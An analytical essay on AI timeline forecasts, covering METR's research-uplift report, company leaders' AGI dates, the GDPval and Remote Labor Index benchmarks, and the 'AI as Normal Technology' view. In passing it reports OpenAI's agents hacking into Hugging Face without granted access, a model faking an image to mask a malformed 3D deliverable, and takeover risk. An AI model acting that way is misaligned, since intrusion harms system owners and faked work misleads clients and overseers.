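Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but he had changed his mind by 22 November. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives several reasons.

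The most important one for TED-AI is that METR's report covers only AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that the resulting system could quickly master other fields, where it would need data that nobody has collected. METR's report seems to have no bearing on that doubt, so the November evidence supports the group's SAR forecast much better than its TED-AI forecast.

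His other reasons apply to SAR as well. METR's confident finding about computation covered only training. Tadepalli thinks it very likely that computation for experiments grew faster, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He calculates that doubling the growth of experiment computation relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

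He also tests the size of the uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment computation, to losing its AI models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computation to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

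These numbers probably understate AI's effect at Anthropic, as Tadepalli partly accepts. The survey was at a different company, and it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already provided. Multiplying his two effects gives about 1.4 (1.24 × 1.11). Hiring or other causes would then have to explain the rest of METR's doubling, or the true acceleration would have to be near the bottom of METR's range.

His remaining evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Many people, including Tadepalli, had thought it was out of the race because its rivals had better internal models to speed up their research. Then Google released strong Gemini models in November, even though its published automation results looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance already determined which company led, Google should have found it harder to catch up. But Google may still be behind on unreleased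 models, and a company can catch up by spending more or copying known methods.

Naam's comparison with workplace data is a stronger objection to the original story's time horizons than to the November forecast, which relies mostly on other measures. He thinks forecasters should now discard their theoretical curves and work from companies' records of real use, although he calls many of the earlier predictions stunningly accurate.

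### Mowshowitz and Christiano

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the group's update but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and that others are updating months later than they should have, because AI companies had been describing their own acceleration all along.

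He and the group disagree less than the headlines suggest. Two forecasters who put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at 45% and 55% would disagree about whether it is "likely" but should prepare in nearly the same way. Mowshowitz wants plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen that year.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave three days of talks about the situation after METR's report. Zvi's *AI #194* quotes him as seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

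Christiano's statement is about the risk of an AI takeover, while the group's forecast is about the SAR milestone. AI could reach that milestone without taking over, because a takeover would also require AI systems to seek control and be able to get it. Christiano also calls the risk "material" without giving a probability. Someone who put it at 5% might well call it material and demand a pause, while still expecting no takeover within the year. His statement therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast of superintelligence by a particular month.

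### What the changing dates are worth

A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked how volatile the group's estimates were, and whether large changes could come with little warning. One such change came in November, when a single report led Lifland to move his SAR median by about three years.

Forecasts should change with new evidence. In 2025 the group moved its forecasts later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Its members were also much less certain than their medians suggest. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. A SAR in 2027 would have surprised him, but he had never excluded it. Kokotajlo's range for an AC was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, so a delay would count more against his forecast.

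The 4% is harder to excuse. Either something quite unlikely happened, METR overestimated the speed-up, or the model was wrong about how AI affects research before it can do all the coding. The third explanation seems most natural, since forecasters had almost no data on that effect when they built the model. It would also mean the model's dates for later stages, on which there are still no data, could be wrong by years in either direction.

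The forecasters' agreement on SAR in November is also less reassuring than it looks, because it came about mainly through both giving great weight to the same report. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, both will probably have to move their forecasts back. Kokotajlo and Lifland had stayed about two years apart on AC from December to August. When a reader pointed out in August that their TED-AI dates had not converged either, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

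For planners, the medians are useful mainly as a sign that a SAR could plausibly arrive within a year or two. They are not precise enough for a government to know whether it has until 2027 or 2029, because the group's own estimates have shifted by more than two years. The model is better for comparing assumptions, such as how much a date depends on current uplift or research taste, and therefore for identifying which measurements would be most useful.

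Mowshowitz thinks that if 2027 ends without a SAR, people who considered one possible should lose some credibility, but only as much as a forecaster who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. That standard is fair for Mowshowitz's own forecast, which put the chance below half. The AI Futures Project said "likely" and should lose more, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, in which case its forecast can't be scored cleanly. The February date will be tested first. If spring 2027 passes without anything close to a SAR, that will be strong evidence against the filtered model but very little against the extrapolation that gives mid-2028.

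## The claim that models will soon outperform experts at most cognitive work

One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is TED-AI, a system that would surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The heads of the leading AI companies have forecast that similar systems will arrive between 2026 and 2030, generally without publishing a forecasting model. Their definitions differ, and some of the systems they describe would not outperform experts.

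### What the company leaders forecast

| Forecaster | Description of the system | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comparable to a new nation of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI with every cognitive ability people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists | 2028 or 2029 |
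| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% by 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |

Amodei introduced his phrase in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to describe AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". The dates come from a statement he made in early 2025. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) quotes another version from about the same time, in which AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. That standard is much lower, because almost nobody can read an X-ray or draft a merger agreement. A model could beat almost all humans at both and still be worse than an ordinary radiologist or lawyer.

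Hassabis has moved his date more than the others. Marcus (2026) points out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that he said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, and a few months later said 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In nine months, the midpoint of his range fell from 7.5 years away to 2.5. His definition is very demanding. One test he proposes is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can come up with general relativity. In January he also required physical skills like an athlete's, which accounts of the October interview don't mention, so a change of definition could explain part of the shift.

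Legg works at the same company, and his date looks similar, but he seems to expect Hassabis's kind of AGI later. In December 2025 he gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028 and expected "full AGI", which could develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. That would put full AGI in the early 2030s. He was still comfortable with the 50% figure in September, but Inc. Russia reports that he raised it to 65% around the end of November. "By 2028" might not include 2028 itself, which matters for a date so close.

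OpenAI's target covers only AI research, so the company could reach it without building a system that outperforms doctors or accountants. Its *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, claims that by the company's own measurements it has reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An automated researcher would presumably have to work without that help, and OpenAI has given itself eighteen months to build one.

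### Interests and calls for a slowdown

All of these forecasters have a financial interest in short timelines, because a company that is two years from AGI can raise money and recruit more easily than one that is twenty years away. Hassabis has said that he used some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously.

Some of them have also called for slower progress, which is hard to explain as a sales tactic. Amodei has called for companies to pace the development of frontier models, and Altman agreed. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg called Amodei's proposal "worth considering" and thought it premature to declare, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had, that AGI had arrived. Hassabis warned of a serious security incident within about two years, though he also said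 that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

These statements make it less likely that the forecasts are only marketing, although a slowdown might suit companies that are already ahead. The forecasts could still be wrong, because people who sincerely fear a technology can overestimate it. The leaders see unreleased models months before anybody else, which is a good reason to listen to them about the next year but a weaker reason to trust them about 2029. Their past predictions have a mixed record.

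### What the argument needs

None of the four has set out a complete argument, but the claim that models will soon do most expert work needs roughly five premises:

1. Test scores keep improving at about their recent rate.
2. Models that do well on clearly specified tasks also do well on open-ended work.
3. The gains extend beyond coding and mathematics.
4. Models become reliable enough that people can stop checking everything they produce.
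5. Using a model costs less than paying a person.

The need for low cost concerns usefulness more than capability.

The best evidence on these premises comes from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two studies that compare models with professionals on paid work. Their results look contradictory at first.

### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to compare models with professionals on ordinary office work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer using a price list and the relevant World Health Organization standards, which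 they must find online.

Experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's on 220 of these tasks, without labels showing which was which. Comparisons took over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

In the first round of OpenAI's test, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The result is harder to dismiss as advertising because a rival's model came first. By February 2026, the top score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

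Later results mostly compare models with each other. In Artificial Analysis's version, an AI judge ranks the models' work and no human work is included, so the scores don't measure how models compare with professionals. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in June. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points *below* its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a newer version of the test. On the usual Elo scale, the judge would therefore prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless presents the model as at the forefront of professional work. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took only 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

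### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, presents a test based mostly on projects that clients had already paid for. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 of their past projects and kept 240 after review, including some from outside the freelance platform. The projects include animated advertisements, 3D models of products, floor plans and music. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

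Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or 6 out of 240. Typical failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and houses that changed appearance between views. Nearly 18% of deliverables had problems like corrupted files.

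The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well they recognise acceptable work. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject almost everything. The evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each comparison.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 still led the table in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in July 2026. The table gives no confidence intervals, but sampling error alone means Fable 5's true rate could be between about 12% and 21%.

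### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The difference in settings is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. The table also includes *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test by the company Mercor of work in banking, consulting and law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
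| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for models | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Short written answers | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | An AI with a checklist | Trained evaluators |
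| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The main reason for the gap is probably that the Remote Labor Index contains an unusual amount of work on images, sound and 3D objects, which models handle much less well than text. The index has so much of this work because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. This rule excluded back-end programming, for example, which models tend to do well.

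Brand and Burnham also attribute the low scores partly to the length of the projects, but the Center for AI Safety later found that a model's success rate on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. A time horizon can therefore describe some kinds of work reasonably well and be nearly meaningless for others.

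The graders also answered different questions. A win on GDPval means an expert preferred the AI's file to one professional's file, even if neither was very good. To pass on the Remote Labor Index, the work has to convince an evaluator that a client would accept it. The first agents also had only an hour per project and free substitutes for programs like Photoshop, which may explain some of the gap.

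GDPval and the index both leave out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team. AI's scores of 74% on GDPval and 15.8% on the index therefore don't measure what share of office work or remote jobs it can do.

### Whether the scores will keep rising

The premise that test trends continue has held up well so far. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months. If they kept growing at that rate, the best model would pass half the projects around January 2027 and 90% around October 2027.

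This extrapolation is probably too fast because the evaluators improved the setup along with the models. Agents originally had at most $30 to spend per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its work. If half of the growth in the log-odds came from these one-off changes, the 50% mark would move to about August 2027 and the 90% mark to early 2029. Nobody has measured that share, but even the slower extrapolation fits Hassabis's date, so the trend in scores isn't the weakest part of the argument.

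### From clear instructions to open-ended work

A GDPval task comes with a full description of what the client wants and where to find the information. Professionals often have to work that out for themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints about which data to use and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to infer what was missing.

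*APEX-Agents* makes the task messier by mixing useful files with irrelevant ones, such as documents from other clients' projects. Models scored much lower on it than on GDPval, even though its tasks take people less than a third as long. *APEX-Agents* also selected tasks that were hard for models, which explains part of the difference.

More recent evidence supports the premise somewhat better. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase tests models on multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points above its predecessor, enough to win about 63% of comparisons between the two. This shows progress on longer and more complex work, though the test again compares models only with other models.

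None of these tests measures whether a model can notice that a client wants the wrong thing, or decide which project is worth doing. METR found that models couldn't design useful evaluations, which suggests they are still weak at that kind of work. Models also have much shorter time horizons in the workplace than on benchmarks. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not mean full automation. Professionals would delegate more execution and spend more time planning and checking, much as programmers already do. That seems right for the tests they reviewed, but models could also get better at judgement for reasons these tests don't capture.

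### Beyond coding and mathematics

Legg changed his mind during a run of results in mathematics and physics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The original version had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of successful technical checks a week later, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not yet recognised it.

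A proof like this is impressive, but it is weak evidence for minimal AGI. Legg would accept that minimal AGI has arrived only if a system passed tests of all typical human cognitive tasks and teams of people then searched for months without finding a weak point. Whether a system meets that standard depends on its weakest ability, and mathematics is one of the models' strongest. For a claim about only *most* expert work, averages across many fields are more relevant.

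Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks from professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them, with an average score of 77.4%. The average is presumably higher because tasks earn partial credit, but an employer may have little use for a workflow that is three-quarters complete. The top five models passed between 51 and 56 tasks each, so their order means little. The scores show that models can do a good deal of professional work outside software, but only where a program or a clear standard can verify the outcome.

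### Reliability and checking

Reliability probably matters most for whether experts' work changes a little or a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time an expert saves by having GPT-5 try a task, checking the result and redoing the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × expert's own time

An expert needed 404 minutes for an average task, and checking took 109. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person, but with a success rate of 39%, it made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. The process would be about 1.8 times as fast at a 74% success rate and only 3.6 times as fast at 100%, because checking would still take 109 minutes. Checking may get quicker with practice, but most of the possible gain comes only when people can safely skip it.

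Users can't skip checking a model's work if rare mistakes are serious. When GPT-5 lost to the professional, other experts rated roughly 29% of its work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost on about 60% of tasks, its work was catastrophic on roughly one task in 55. Later models are better, but not yet dependable. Artificial Analysis found that when GPT-6 Astra failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 92% for its predecessor.

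Small error rates also compound over a long job. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 50-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, a difference a user would hardly notice on any single step, it would succeed 95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the whole job and that mistakes are independent. If a model's mistakes all come from occasionally misunderstanding a job, the same 98% average could mean that it does 98% of jobs flawlessly and gets the other 2% entirely wrong.

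Error correction changes the result even more. Suppose a checker catches 90% of mistakes and never rejects a correct step, and the model redoes each rejected step with the same 98% chance of success on every attempt. The chance that a step ends up right is then 0.98 ÷ (1 − 0.02 × 0.9), or about 99.8%.

| Share of mistakes caught | Success on the 50-step job |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
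| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A model can be unreliable at each step and still reliable overall if its mistakes are visible, it can undo them, and the checker doesn't make the same ones. Programming often meets these conditions, since a test can reveal a bug and the programmer can restore the earlier version. But an agent that sends a customer the wrong quote can't unsend it. A second copy of the same model may also misread the customer's request in the same way as the first, and then extra rounds of checking achieve very little.

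The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence on both sides. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a separate AI critic inspected each deliverable and sent it back for revision. However, an AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every good project, about two-thirds of what it accepted was bad. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom whose 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which is the kind of computer work that models are still poor at.

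Human checkers aren't perfect either. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. An employer might reasonably stop checking an AI that made mistakes as rarely as a trusted colleague. But nobody has yet shown that models are that reliable across most professional work.

### Cost

The premise about cost already holds for many short office tasks if one counts only the price of running the model. An average GDPval task cost $361 in expert time, while GPT-5 attempted it for less than a dollar. Checking the result cost another $86. A model a hundred times as expensive to run as GPT-5 would therefore slightly less than double the combined cost of running the model and checking its work.

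The cost comparison is less favourable to AI on harder projects. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every project in the Remote Labor Index and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950, compared with $633 for the average freelancer. Most attempts cost less than the limit, which lowers the $950 figure, but that figure also excludes the cost of identifying the acceptable deliverables. The projects that AI can do may also be cheaper than average. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money.

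A higher success rate would solve much of this. At 50%, with the same $150 budget, each acceptable project would cost $300, even if the price of running models never fell. A client would still have to pay somebody to review the files and decide which projects to keep.

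## AI as Normal Technology: the case for gradual change

Even a model that did expert work reliably and cheaply would change little until firms bought it, learned to use it and reorganized their work around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect these steps to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, and became the best-known alternative to it.

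"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies and predicts that AI will be comparably important. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species whose intelligence determines what happens to everyone else.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It is also partly a recommendation, because they think people can and should keep AI under control as they would any other tool. This makes the essay harder to score than a forecast with a date.

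### Four stages and their speed limits

Most arguments about AI timelines concern invention, the arrival of a new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from innovation (turning the capability into a product), adoption (people learning to use the product) and adaptation (organisations and laws changing to suit it). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a suitable way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

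| Stage | Example | Measure | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of uplift | Awkward final details; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

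Innovation is slow because a product has to work in conditions that its developers didn't test. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) discusses one of the essay's examples, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

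Slow adoption also holds back innovation. Self-driving cars had to encounter rare hazards on real roads before they could handle them, but regulators and companies would only allow more cars on the road as the cars got safer. Narayanan thinks language models are entering a similar phase, because they have learned most of what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Waymo's cars with AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. A system learning to negotiate contracts can't practise by failing a million times, as a chess program can, because its failures have real consequences. If most office work is like driving in this respect, each generation of AI can come only after people have widely used the previous one. Programming and mathematics are closer to chess, which is consistent with how quickly models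 have improved at them.

### What happened when factories electrified

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor and gained little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, different management and workers with different training. Nearly forty years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station, in 1882, and a clear effect on productivity.

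IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam also came slowly, only after 1830, about six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the sectors that used steam were too small to affect the whole economy much. If a sector produces 3% of output and doubles its productivity, the whole economy gains only about 3%.

A law firm might similarly give its junior lawyers a model that drafts contracts in minutes, but keep billing by the hour and having a partner read every page. To get most of the benefit, it would have to change its pricing, its hiring and probably its rules on who is responsible for mistakes.

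The comparison with electricity has limits. The economist Paul Krugman thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early. Forty years is therefore not a standard delay. Firms also need fewer new buildings to use AI, since they can get it over their existing internet connections. But rules and institutions can be as hard to replace as buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the delay is plainly very costly.

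### Why benchmarks measure usefulness poorly

Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can practise law, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Narayanan calls this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people think it measures. The exam is more informative about people, because someone who has learned that much law can usually also follow a client's story and notice when something is missing. A model may have the legal knowledge without these other abilities.

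He divides legal uses of AI into processing information, such as searching and summarising documents, and work that takes judgement, such as crafting an argument. Good results on the first kind are weak evidence that AI can do the second. Even cheap, competent legal work might not help clients much. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many arguments for the same money, they may file twice as many. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of arms race to absorb many of AI's gains in law and in scientific research.

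In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would surpass them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this to any identified ability at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, even a model that passed a valid test of every task in a job might not replace the person who does it.

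### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" to mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have far more of it than people had ten thousand years ago because of tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions, although our brains have hardly changed. They conclude that a more intelligent AI isn't automatically more powerful. In an interview summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Kapoor argued that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to gain power in the real world.

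Intelligence and power can be separated for many kinds of power. However good a model is at planning payments, it can't move a company's money until somebody connects it to the bank account. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anybody giving them access. Human choices still mattered, since people had chosen to run those agents and to rely on inadequate safeguards. But the agents got in because they were good at hacking. Intelligence and power are harder to separate where access depends on computer security.

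### Predictions about capability and about effects

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly, so METR's trend line could continue to 2030 without refuting their main claim. Many readers took their essay to be a forecast of weak models, and interest in it surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they called the surge strange, because neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

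They do make some predictions about capability, though. Several appear in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* authors, published in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

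| Prediction | Subject | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models could beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Capability | On course |
| AI may still be unreliable at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Capability | Open |
| AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | Capability | Disputed |
| AI won't clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Capability | Doubtful |
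| Scaling up language models in a laboratory won't produce strong AGI | Capability | Open |
| People will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Capability | Open |
| Transformative economic effects will take decades | Effects | Consistent with most data so far |
| Specifying tasks and controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work | Effects | Partly visible in programming |

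The 50-year prediction is very strong because it would be wrong if AI outperformed people in every job by 2040, even if firms were slow to use it. The guide is right that Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that AI progress will soon stall, but they disagree with the AI Futures Project about what AI will be able to do, as well as how quickly people will adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their predictions about forecasting and persuasion on a general argument that few real tasks are like chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage. They think trained teams with simple tools can already forecast elections about as well as the available information allows. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason to expect evolution on the savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed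 their point, because human ability depends on tools and training, and the tools can include AI. Counting AI as a tool makes their prediction more likely to be right but less informative, since a team that used a language model for nearly all of its forecasting could match the model even if the people contributed little.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), considers both predictions already false or soon to be false. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the prediction about persuasion look much less likely, but doesn't quite refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests even though it costs money.

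According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents in 2026 could do many of an assistant's tasks, but whether any of them met that standard depends on how much setup and supervision "out of the box" allows.

### How far AI has spread through firms

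Narayanan's slides use adoption figures from around the time of the essay. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of these ranges imply that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of working hours to raise productivity by 10%. Better models could raise the gain per hour, so the total gain may not stay as low as it was in 2025.

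The share of firms reporting AI use on the same US Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Firms count as users long before they reorganise their work. If the odds that a firm uses AI kept growing at this rate, half of firms would use it after about 3.4 more years and 90% after about nine. This is a rough estimate from only two data points, but it is faster than the spread of electrification and much slower than the pace in *AI 2027*.

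Large firms are moving faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. This would fit with firms buying the technology first and reorganising later. However, the question covers *any* effect, so a firm that gained 0.1% one year and 5% the next would count the same both times. Firms also have to guess how much of their profit comes from AI.

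### What happened to programmers' output

METR's 2025 trial, the best-designed early study of its kind, found that AI slowed programmers down without their noticing. It covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. In METR's later study, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these estimates understate the speedup because of who agreed to take part. That problem will grow as AI gets more useful and fewer people accept random assignment.

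Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The release then goes 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3 times as fast. Even with instant coding, it would go only about 1.6 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of limit, and the flat downloads suggest another, since users have limited time to try new software. But AI could also take over some of the remaining 64%, such as testing and documentation, which would raise the limit.

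### What happened to young workers

The employment data fit less well with the view that change will be gradual. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford study the payroll records of millions of American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers.

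They find no widespread displacement, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. A 19% gap is large, though, and it opened within a few years. Firms may be able to cut junior hiring faster than they can reorganise, because a manager who thinks AI can do the easy work only has to leave a post empty. Other causes, such as technology companies reversing their pandemic hiring spree, could account for some of the gap. Even if AI caused all of it, effects this concentrated could hurt young workers a lot while barely changing national employment or output.

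### Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

People who think AI is spreading exceptionally fast often cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with services that launched by invitation or with little content. A year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users, so growth had slowed sharply after the first curious users signed up.

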